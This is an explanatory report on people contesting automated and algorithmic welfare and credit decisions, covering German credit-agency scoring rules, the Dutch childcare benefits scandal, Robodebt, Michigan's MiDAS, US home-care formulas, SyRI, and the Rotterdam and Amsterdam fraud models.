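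Under the same act, as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), Germany's official law gazette, a lender that refuses a consumer loan because of information from a credit agency must promptly tell the applicant what information it received. This makes a false entry easier to find than an American reason code does, because she sees the record itself instead of a phrase such as "missed payments". Credit agencies must also tell people within 30 days when they record arrears on a loan. The false entry in the invented example would probably not trigger that notice, because an unpaid phone bill isn't a loan.

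Section 37a also bans scores from using age, sex, names, data from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, and address data. The section doesn't specify whether the time someone has lived at an address counts as address data. If it does, SCHUFA can no longer award up to 94 points for it, which solves the soldier's problem without her having to prove anything about other soldiers.

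However, Bitkom (2026), a German digital industry association, objected that an absolute ban on address and account data would endanger established methods of preventing fraud and work against consumers' interests. The ban on account data could hurt the applicant with six years of rent payments. Her bank account contains the best evidence of those payments, but a score is not allowed to use it, so she would have to present the evidence herself when she contests the refusal.

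vzbv's 2025 paper describes a woman in Berlin who found a negative entry from a mobile phone company with which she said she had no contract. SCHUFA told her that it records what companies report, and neither the phone company nor its debt collector would answer her. None of the new rights to information would have been enough for her, because she already knew which entry was hurting her and who had reported it.

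About one in four people who responded to vzbv's call for experiences described wrong data, though they were not a representative sample. The federation wants credit agencies to have to prove that a disputed entry is correct, instead of sending people back to the company that reported it. Section 37a partly meets this demand by keeping an older rule on unpaid bills. Unless a company has other grounds, such as a court judgment, an agency may count a bill in a score only if the person has received two written reminders and hasn't disputed it. But the agency often depends on the company to report a dispute, and a company that ignores a person's letters is unlikely to pass them on.

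## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits and made many of them repay everything they had received. Some families lost their homes, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The scandal had three causes, though people often describe it as being about a biased algorithm. A model selected applications for checking, officials investigated whole groups of parents, and a strict repayment rule meant a family could lose its entire benefit over a small gap in the paperwork. Better explanations would have helped far more with some of these causes than with others.

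### What happened

Childcare benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. About 583,000 households received it, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP). Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the state pays up to 96% of the cost for families on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes. The benefits office, a branch of the tax authority, pays in advance and works out the final amount later. Families get the money when they need it, but they may have to pay some of it back, and fraudsters can collect it before anyone checks.

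From 2011, politicians pressed the office to fight fraud. The pressure grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. In 2013, the office started using its risk model, and the tax authority set up a team to pursue organised fraud.

In 2014 the office began to suspect a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of parents who used it. The National Ombudsman, who handles complaints against the government, examined the treatment of 232 of these families. In his 2017 report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, he called their treatment disproportionately harsh.

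In 2016 the agency found that the tax authority kept parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere raised the alarm after half of its parents, almost all of them with foreign backgrounds, lost their benefits. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reports that complaints from the agency and the nursery led to the AP's investigation. The lawyer Eva González Pérez represented the Eindhoven parents in court. From 2018 journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws uncovered much of the rest, while the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept questioning ministers.

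In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent, and resigned the next month. By June 2021, according to Amnesty International, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received the money. Nobody knows exactly how many families the tax authority wronged, and the compensation scheme has made the number harder to establish.

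### The risk classification model

The model estimated how likely an application was to be incorrect. The office classed past applications as correct or incorrect and trained the model on them. It kept adding new examples, so the AP calls the model self-learning. Training produced a scorecard with several dozen indicators, such as the number of children and the distance between the home and the nursery. Each application received points for each indicator, and the total became a risk score between 0 and 1.

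One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Dutch citizens with a second nationality counted as Dutch. On the scorecard for May 2018, the two answers were nine points apart, though the published extract doesn't show how much nine points changed the final score. The director of the benefits office said that not being Dutch raised the risk, but that nobody could get a high score for that reason alone.

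By law, some foreigners can claim the benefit only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. It gave a German nurse who was entitled to the benefit a higher risk score than an otherwise identical Dutch nurse.

Every month the model scored all new applications and changes, and officials checked the 100 with the highest scores by hand. The office also said that it checked, in principle, everything that scored above 0.8. These officials were the operators, and the system did not show them why it had selected a case. They could look up the applicant's data, telephone her, ask for documents or call her in. The office could withhold her payments in the meantime.

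The tax authority said it had used the citizenship indicator since 2013, but the AP could confirm this only from March 2016 because nobody had documented the earlier training. The indicator was dropped in October 2018 because training showed that it no longer helped to predict errors, not because it was discriminatory. It might have stayed if it had still helped with prediction.

The Dutch government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. It added that the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) had not shown that officials ended anyone's benefit because of nationality. Amnesty replied that the discrimination had already happened when the model selected people for checks. Amnesty seems right, because checks alone can produce unequal harm. Suppose gaps in paperwork are equally common among Dutch and foreign families, at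 5%, but the office checks 1% of the Dutch families and 2% of the foreign ones. Out of 100,000 families in each group, it will catch 50 Dutch families and 100 foreign ones.

The model can explain only part of the scandal. At 100 applications a month, officials would have checked about 3,100 in the 31 months for which the AP could document the citizenship indicator. The real number may be higher because of the 0.8 threshold, but tens of thousands of parents came forward. Amnesty describes the model as a small but important part of the affair.

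### The group investigations

Officials, not the model, chose the groups to investigate. The anti-fraud team mainly looked for organisers of fraud and often suspected childcare businesses. Its cases began with a tip from the police, a health service or another part of the tax authority. The tip might be that a childminder's hours did not add up, or that several people had logged in from one internet address.

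An official then pulled the records of everyone connected with the tip, including their nationalities, and summarised them in a short report called a quick scan. Colleagues discussed these reports every two weeks and decided what to do next, relying mainly on their own experience because the office had no fixed policy. They sometimes also looked up the parents' risk scores, but the tax authority told the AP that the model never selected these cases.

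The benefits office recorded nationality because it considered a group with a shared background more likely to be organised. In January 2014 the tax authority found false deductions for charitable gifts in the tax returns of 120 to 150 people, filed from an address linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam. The benefits office responded by retrieving data on every Ghanaian who had recently claimed a benefit, including 6,047 who had claimed for childcare. Its own quick scan found no clear link between nationality and abuse. The tax authority says it took the matter no further, but the Dutch data protection authority (AP) could not verify this.

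A month later, two identity numbers from an old fraud case became active again. In response, the office retrieved data on all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit in the previous seven months. It classed 246 of them as risky and decided to call them to a service desk.

Amnesty International also reports that officials referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". These officials knew the reasons for suspicion because they had supplied them.

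### The rule that took back the whole benefit

The office could reclaim the whole benefit if a childcare contract lacked a signature or a parent paid their own share late or incompletely. In an invented example, two families with childcare costs of €8,000 each could both have to repay their whole benefit because they cannot prove that they paid the last €100 of their share.

| | Low income | High income |
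|---|---|---|
| Benefit received | €7,680 | €2,664 |
| Family's own share | €320 | €5,336 |
| Share it can't prove it paid | €100 | €100 |
| **Repayment under the strict rule** | **€7,680** | **€2,664** |
| Repayment in proportion to the gap | €96 | €33 |

The poorer family has to repay nearly three times as much for the same gap, because it received more help. It may also have to pay all at once. The office automatically added a finding of deliberate intent or gross negligence if someone it had labelled a fraudster had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000 in total. That finding barred her from paying in instalments. In the example, only the poorer family owes more than €3,000. According to Amnesty International, the office used the €3,000 limit only to get through thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly.

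The office also had a financial reason to apply the rule strictly, because it had to recover enough money to cover the cost of fighting fraud. Full repayments made that target much easier to reach.

The strict rule may also have affected the model. The AP doesn't describe how officials labelled the training examples, but if they classed applications with missing signatures as incorrect, the model would have learned to find people who struggle with forms as well as people who cheat.

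### A parent's attempt to contest

The mother in the low-income family first receives a letter asking her to prove she is entitled to the benefit. She sends her contract, the childminder's annual statement and her bank records. The office replies that the evidence is insufficient but doesn't mention the €100. When she asks what is missing, nobody tells her. Amnesty International, drawing on the ombudsman's report and the parliamentary inquiry, describes this experience as common. The office consistently refused to explain its decisions.

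Then the office sets her benefit at zero and demands €7,680. She has six weeks to object, and the office itself decides on the objection. If it rejects it, she can go to a district court, and after that to the Council of State, the highest court for benefits disputes. The procedure could take years, while a family that couldn't pay fell further behind on its rent.

Parents also had trouble finding out what the tax office knew about them. The parliamentary inquiry found that the office had withheld relevant documents from parents and judges. In December 2019, after more than a year of press coverage, some of the Eindhoven parents finally received their files, with page after page of text blacked out. The state secretary responsible, Menno Snel, resigned that month.

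The missing information was often crucial. If the mother had paid the €100 in cash and still had the receipt, one sentence from the office would have prompted her to send it. But if she had never paid, knowing the reason would not have helped, because until October 2019 the Council of State would have ruled against her.

### Why the highest court upheld the rule, and when it stopped

The Council of State concluded from two provisions that the office had no power to ask for less than full repayment, however harsh the result. The childcare law gave parents a benefit towards costs they had actually paid, which the Council took to mean that a parent who hadn't paid her full share had no right to any benefit. The general law on benefits stated that a person owes a repayment "in its entirety". District courts generally followed the Council's interpretation.

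Judges had reasons for this. Parliament had intended the law to be strict, and a court that softened it case by case would have treated similar parents differently. But the inquiry concluded that the administrative courts had neglected their duty to protect individual citizens.

On 23 October 2019 the Council changed course in two rulings. It held that a parent who had paid part of her share was entitled to a proportional benefit, and that the office had to weigh her interests before deciding how much to reclaim. Under these rulings, the mother would have owed €96 or less. Parliament hadn't changed the repayment provision. The Council decided that even if a parent owed the whole amount, the office was not obliged to collect it. In a 2021 review of its own rulings, the Council acknowledged that it had kept to the strict line for too long.

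The change came two years after the ombudsman's report, during the press coverage. The timing suggests that public criticism mattered, but doesn't prove it. A clearer explanation of the rule can't have caused the change, because the Council had been publishing the rule in its judgments for years.

### Would an official who knew the reasons have stopped the harm?

The table compares what more understanding would probably have done about each cause.

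| Cause | If officials had known the reasons | If parents had known the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The model selected an application | Shorter, better-aimed checks | Useful replies, and earlier complaints about the citizenship indicator |
| The office suspected a group | Little change, because they already knew | A chance to show that their own records were in order |
| The strict rule took back the benefit | No change | Success for parents who had the missing proof, and no change for the others |

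Knowing why an application had a high score would have helped officials process the honest, correct ones. For example, if the main reason was a long distance between home and nursery, an official could have phoned the mother, learned that the nursery was next to her workplace, and released the payment that day. Without the reason, the official had to check everything or send a general request for documents.

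Explanations could have done more if the office had used them to help parents. The director told the AP that the model was meant to catch errors early and spare people large repayments later, which is a good purpose. If the office had treated mistakes as something to fix, an official who knew that a mother's contract lacked a signature could have asked her to sign it before the mistake cost her anything.

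It is less likely that officials would have corrected the bias against foreigners, since they could already see each applicant's nationality on their screens. In the European Commission's experiment on hiring and lending, professionals who could see that a system penalised Italians still let it influence them. If an official found that a foreign parent's paperwork really was incomplete, knowing that citizenship had contributed to the score would not have changed that.

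In early 2018, one employee questioned what nationality added to the quick scans, and in April reported that they would no longer include it. Officials nevertheless went on retrieving the data until managers ended the practice 14 months later, in June 2019. An operator who understood the practice could therefore improve their own part of the work, but this did not end the practice elsewhere.

In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist at the benefits office, advised managers in a memo that the office had acted wrongly towards the parents in the Eindhoven case and should compensate them. Palmen understood the problem but lacked the power to act on it. The managers did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

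Officials who decided on repayments also understood the strict rule. Until October 2019 they could say that the highest court required them to apply it. This defence is reasonable for a junior official with many cases to handle, but weaker for the office's leaders, who had defended the strict reading in court and could have asked ministers to change the law.

### Would parents who knew the reasons have won?

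Parents with complete records would have gained the most from a letter saying which document was missing, because they could then have sent it. The office would have needed only one sentence to tell them. Nobody seems to have counted how many such parents there were, so it is impossible to say how much of the scandal these letters would have prevented. They would still have been the easiest improvement available, and the office could have written them without explaining the model.

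Parents at a suspected agency needed to know that the office doubted it. A mother could then have shown that a childminder had looked after her children for the hours she claimed. But if the agency had kept bad records, she might have been unable to prove it, even if she was honest.

Knowing about the citizenship indicator would have given foreign parents grounds to complain of discrimination. The AP opened its investigation in 2017 after a tip about nationality data. If the letters sent from 2013 had listed citizenship among the reasons for a check, such complaints might have started four years earlier. They could have led the office to remove the indicator and cancel some unfair checks, but a parent with a real €100 gap would still have faced the strict rule if the office had found the gap another way.

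She could not have won by proving that the rule was disproportionate, because the Council of State already knew how large the repayments were. The Council had to change its reading of the law, and parents could make that happen only by working together and with lawyers, journalists and MPs. Better information would have helped the parents find each other sooner. The two childcare businesses noticed the pattern early because they dealt with many parents at once. A loan officer might notice in the same way that a phone company keeps reporting false debts.

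Legal rights to an explanation might not have covered many of these parents either. An official had reviewed the applications the model selected, so the tax authority could have argued that the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions did not apply. Amnesty International therefore wants governments to explain such decisions to the people affected, regardless of how much a human was involved.

### Findings and fines

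The AP relied on information from the tax authority, which did not know, or did not disclose, what was in its own systems. In July 2017 the tax authority told the AP in writing that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office acknowledged that this statement had been wrong or incomplete. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reported that in May 2018 the tax authority's systems still listed 1.4 million people with dual nationality.

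The AP fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) for three violations:

- keeping the second nationalities of Dutch citizens until June 2020 without needing them
- using citizenship in the risk model from at least March 2016 to October 2018
- using nationality in investigations of organised fraud from at least January 2016 to February 2019

The AP found the second and third practices discriminatory as well as unlawful. The minister admitted all three violations and said the citizenship indicator should never have been used. Only one of the three violations concerned the model, but the AP's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, presented the case as one in which "unlawful processing with an algorithm" had violated the right to non-discrimination, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

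In 2022 the AP added a fine of €3.7 million over a separate blacklist called FSV. The tax authority had used the list to record fraud suspicions and requests for information about at least 244,273 people, and consulted it when building risk models. Neither fine dealt with the strict repayment rule, which lay outside data protection law, so the tax authority could have followed every privacy rule and still demanded €7,680 over a gap of €100.

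### Compensation in 2026

Seven years after the Council of State changed course, the government is still compensating victims. It told parliament in *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* that it has finished almost all the individual assessments of parents and is now handling claims for further losses. Palmen, whose memo managers ignored, is now the state secretary in charge.

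Parents can claim for further losses through the government or through a foundation called SGH. The foundation settles about 300 claims a month, fewer than half of the 675 or more it would need to settle to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Palmen has appointed a task force to speed up the foundation's work. Parents wait 180 days before the foundation starts on a claim, according to *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Moinat, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions based on a report in *Trouw*.

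The government may also have paid many people whom the office never wronged. In June the newspaper *NRC* reported, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Each received €30,000 or more, for a total of at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, that the mistakes delayed help for real victims, and that the ministry will not reclaim the money.

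Paying a fixed sum quickly was an understandable response to years of delay, and asking these parents for more paperwork would have been cruel. But fixed payments meant deciding about thousands of people without looking closely at each of them, which had also been the problem with the group investigations. Still, wrongly paying a family does it far less harm than wrongly penalising it.

Children have had to seek redress separately from their parents. Some had been taken into care, and the government had promised to reassess all their files. *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (EenVandaag, 2026) reported in September that the government would not do so for now. In a judgment published on 25 November, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one wronged parent. The MPs van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti have asked the government about the ruling in *Een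 uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026). If the ruling stands, other families may be able to bring similar claims.

The rules of the compensation scheme have also been hard to follow. Enneking (2026) reports in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* that in October the government proposed a law to clarify which steps parents and municipalities must take, by when, and what support is available.

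### The call to halt profiling

After the scandal, the government set up a State Commission against Discrimination and Racism. On 7 May 2026 the commission published an interim report on data-driven profiling, the use of data analysis to select people for checks. It called on the government to end its current uses of such profiling and restrict new ones. Sennay Ghebreab, who led the work with Linnet Taylor, said in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) that profiling had increased in recent years. The commission repeated its call in its final report in June, according to Cursor's *State Commission*.

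A halt would have stopped the risk model and, if it also covered searches by nationality, much of the work on the group investigations. The strict rule would have stayed in place. Officials would still have checked some families, and any of those with a small gap would still have lost everything.

Halting the use of a model also means that officials must check more families to find the same number of errors. Suppose that 2% of all applications contain a serious error, compared with 20% of those that a model selects. To find 20 errors, officials would need to check 100 selected applications or 1,000 random ones, and every check is a burden on a family. But random checks treat everyone alike, and they show how common errors are in each group, which a model trained on past suspicions can't. The case for choosing people at random is stronger when the consequences of a check are harsher, and it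 was very strong in 2014, when a missing signature could ruin a family.

The government has already declined a milder measure, which was to require all public services to use a discrimination test developed by the commission. In the test, staff spend four group sessions looking for ways their own work could treat people unfairly. Parliament wanted the requirement, but the home affairs minister refused, DutchNews (2026) reported. The test relies on an organisation to recognise its own faults, so it might not have exposed much at a tax authority that gave the AP a false account of its data. But it might have given the employee who questioned the use of nationality in 2018 an earlier chance to do so.

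## Who found the errors in other welfare systems

Parents, childcare businesses, journalists and MPs exposed the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, while officials who saw the problem lacked the power to stop it. Six other welfare systems help to show whether that was unusual. The comparison covers what the staff of each system understood, what the agency told claimants, who found the error, and how long that took.

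### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Australia's Robodebt scheme divided a person's yearly income evenly across fortnights. This could create a false debt, because benefits depend on what the person actually earned in each fortnight.

Suppose a student has no work for the first half of the year and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. She then finds a job paying A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. For simplicity, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

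| While she was claiming | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Benefit she received | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| **Debt** | **A$0** | **A$5,850** |

In one example, a woman reported her income correctly and received exactly what she was due, yet the robodebt scheme would claim A$5,850 from her. Averaging causes no error for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't have steady earnings, as Peter Whiteford, an expert for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Students are especially vulnerable to these errors because the academic year and the tax year start at different times.

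*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the royal commission, estimated that the government raised A$1.73 billion in false debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The debts went back as far as 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Some people would therefore have needed payslips more than five years old.

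Disability or distress prevented some people from answering the letters, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The agency was supposed to exempt or help vulnerable people, but the markers identifying them in their files often lapsed.

People who did contest their debts could win. A tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases, but the agency kept using it against everyone else. The student could have her A$5,850 debt cancelled, but that would not change the method that produced it. Engstrom (2024) notes in *The Automated State* that individual challenges to benefit decisions generally do little to fix systemic problems.

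The scheme survived even though people understood it. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says that victims, public servants, community groups and lawyers raised concerns for almost five years, and that ministers dismissed or ignored them. That statement comes from a government criticising its political opponents, but the commission's account is similar. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says that public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, yet the government kept going until November 2019, when the scheme was facing defeat in the Federal Court. In 2020 the government cut all debts based on averaging to zero.

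Compensation took longer still. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million for the victims, who had received about A$112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which exceeds the total debt the government tried to claim.

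### The same mistake in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, the American state of Michigan let a computer system called MiDAS decide, with no staff checking its decisions, whether people had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. Government Technology reported that the state's unemployment agency later acknowledged the system had falsely accused about 20,000 people. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and that the state reviewed some of them and found 93% of those were wrong.

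The agency also reviewed about 28,000 fraud findings in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had rechecked 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, though other differences between the two sets of cases may explain part of the gap. Staff were still a poor safeguard, since almost half of the rechecked findings were wrong.

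Averaging was again the cause in 72% of the reversals. Employers reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over its 13 weeks. A man who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks and then lost his job would appear to have earned $500 in every week, including the seven when he was claiming benefits. Any staff member who knew the figure was a quarterly total could have seen the problem, but nearly 5,000 of these false findings went through with staff involved. The US Department of Labor eventually disallowed the practice.

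People accused of fraud in Michigan often didn't know what they had to answer. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the state's auditor told the agency to explain its accusations better. In 2014 the notices were so poor that people missed the deadline for appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). When people did appeal, the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of cases.

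The agency should have recognized the problem early from that figure, since it was losing almost every time someone made it defend an accusation. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) describes a backlog of appeals that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, and lawyers who travelled to fraud hearings and learned on arrival that the case had been dismissed. These dismissals helped the accused, but they also meant that no judge examined the accusations.

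The automatic decisions stopped after 22 months, but the agency took two more years to finish its review. In August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

### Home-care formulas in court

In 2016 Arkansas cut the home care of many disabled people after it began using a scoring tool to set their weekly hours. The care came from Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Nearly half of the recipients lost a large part of their hours, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes over AI systems.

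These people knew without being told that something had gone wrong. A woman whose carer suddenly comes for 20 fewer hours a week knows that her illness hasn't improved. But she can't tell from her own case whether the formula contains a mistake or the state has decided to spend less. Legal aid groups and recipients sued, which forced the state to hand over evidence showing that the formula allotted too few hours and failed to account for certain conditions.

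State officials defended the tool as "much more objective" than human assessors, who might have favourites. That criticism of assessors is fair, since two people with the same needs could receive different hours, but a formula that omits a medical condition is wrong about everyone who has it. Officials also pointed out that some people had gained hours. They argued that recipients had to use the agency's own appeals before going to court, but the state's Supreme Court rejected that argument.

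Pi and colleagues also report that the state made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting changes to the formula. This tactic matters more for the right to contest because, although each exception restored care to someone who needed it, it also took the person with the most reason to keep fighting out of the dispute.

The plaintiffs won in federal and state courts, and Arkansas replaced the tool in 2019. A 2023 settlement required the state to pay damages and to give a detailed explanation whenever it reduces someone's hours. Recipients gained this right seven years after the cuts, and only because lawyers had already found the faults.

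In a similar case in Idaho, the state refused to disclose its Medicaid budget formula, saying it was a trade secret. People who had lost support sued in 2012, arguing that the secrecy gave them no real chance to contest the cuts. In 2017 the state agreed to replace the formula and improve appeals. It was so slow to do this that in March 2025 a court held the department in contempt and appointed someone to supervise it.

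Missouri avoided some of this by publishing a new Medicaid eligibility formula before using it. Legal aid groups and a formal audit found systemic errors, and the state delayed the change until October 2024. Some people still lost coverage, though fewer than early projections suggested. Missouri's legal aid groups had the same kind of expertise as those in Arkansas, but they could use it before the formula affected anyone.

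### A system nobody outside could test

The Dutch government's SyRI system looked for fraud by combining records from bodies such as the tax authority, municipalities and the police. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how it worked. A separate bureau replaced names with codes, compared the records with a risk model, and restored the names of people who looked suspicious. The social affairs ministry then examined these people and decided which of them to report to the participating bodies.

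The government gave a few examples of what might count as suspicious, such as a sharp rise in someone's bank balance or owning several garages and vehicles. It kept the model, the algorithm and the ministry's method of analysis secret, even from parliament and the judges, because it feared that fraudsters would learn to avoid detection. The law also didn't require anyone to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or flagged them. Someone flagged because a car was wrongly registered in her name could not have challenged the flag if nobody had told her about it.

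Six organisations, including privacy groups and a trade union, sued the state. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life. It accepted that fighting fraud with new technology was a legitimate aim, but found the law too opaque and its safeguards too weak. It also saw a risk that SyRI would treat poverty or an immigrant background as grounds for suspicion, since the government had used the system only in poor neighbourhoods.

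The case was about the law's safeguards, so it didn't establish how often SyRI flagged innocent people. Only about five projects appear to have taken place, and the harm was probably much smaller than in the childcare affair. Secrecy had protected SyRI from criticism, but the state couldn't rely on it in court, because the court couldn't verify that such an intrusion was necessary.

The Dutch data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills, criticised the plans in 2014, about six years before the ruling. The government largely ignored them, and parliament passed the law without a debate. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* reported that after the ruling the government proposed a law allowing even broader data-sharing, which critics called "Super-SyRI".

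### How journalists tested Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam used a model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model turned 315 facts about each person into a score between 0 and 1, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year. Investigators could visit people's homes and count the toothbrushes to see who lived there. Small errors in a person's paperwork could lead to a cut in benefits or a large repayment.

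Few recipients knew that the model existed. Journalists obtained it after almost two years of requests and negotiations, as Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* recounts. The city gave them the model and its code but refused to release the training data for privacy reasons. It then sent them charts whose underlying code accidentally contained the data, without names or addresses.

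In their main test, the journalists made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and kept everything else the same. They ran the model on both copies and compared how many people in each scored above the cutoff for the riskiest tenth of the original data. Stewart would let a rejected applicant test her own record this way, but the journalists could test thousands of records at once.

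| Comparison | How much more often the model flagged the first group |
|---|---|
| Poor Dutch and good Dutch | About 2.2 times as often |
| Women and men | 1.25 times as often |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | More than 5 times as often |

The last row changes several facts together, including language, children and money problems, so it doesn't measure the effect of migration alone.

These results show that the model used such facts against people, but not that it was wrong more often about them. The journalists couldn't check this because the city withheld information on who had actually broken the rules. The data also came from past investigations and didn't represent all recipients. Age affected the score more than anything else, but the data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set of the same size would have had about 880. Some of the altered records may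 have described unlikely people, such as a man over 60 with a small child. The journalists repeated their tests on artificial data and mostly got similar results.

The city's own evaluation is stronger evidence that the model was poor. In that evaluation, the model was only 50% better than choosing people at random. When Rotterdam chose people at random, it found a breach of the rules, deliberate or not, in about 21% of cases. If the 50% applies to that figure, roughly two-thirds of the people the model selected had not broken any rules.

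The staff didn't fully understand the model either. It recorded each person's language as a number, which was 0 for many people. The city admitted it didn't know what 0 meant, but people with a 0 were more likely than average to get a high score.

By Lighthouse Reports' own account, Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, after internal assessments found bias that the city couldn't remove. Rotterdam's Court of Audit had also warned about the language data. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) credits the journalists' 2023 investigation with forcing the suspension. The journalists deserve credit for measuring the bias and making it public, but they didn't discover it.

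### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam designed its Smart Check model to avoid these mistakes. Caseworkers were deciding which welfare applications needed investigation, and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped a model could select fewer people and do so more accurately.

The city chose a type of model that shows how each fact affects the score, and used only 15 facts, none of them gender, nationality or age. It wrote instructions and provided training to counter automation bias. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for the system in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flagged application, another would investigate it if necessary, and a third would make the decision.

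The city also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. Its comments led the city to drop age and some other facts from the model. The council still opposed the whole project, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop, but the city went ahead.

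Amsterdam first tested the model on past applications and had experts recheck those the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for Dutch and non-Dutch citizens.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
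| Applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flagged applicants with nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the fourth, because its flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. No model can equalise all of these measures if the true rate of problems differs between the groups. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

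To reduce the gap, it retrained the model with different weights on past cases. Applications from people with non-Western nationalities counted for less if they had merited investigation and for more if they had not. The original model had wrongly flagged non-Western applicants almost twice as often as Western ones, and in testing the new one treated the two groups nearly equally. However, the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

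In mid-2023 the city tried the new model on almost 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications with real problems. The pilot was so small that chance could explain part of the reversal, but the city couldn't rule out discrimination and ended the project in November 2023. It had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

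Analysts found the new bias by combining the answers of the employees who checked the flagged applications. The checks therefore helped measure the bias as well as protect individuals. The Participation Council had feared a discriminatory system from the start, but it could not have predicted which groups the model would treat worse.

Outsiders needed the city's help to check its account. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says this was apparently the first such arrangement. The arrangement depends on trusting the city, which also failed to reproduce some of its earlier results exactly.

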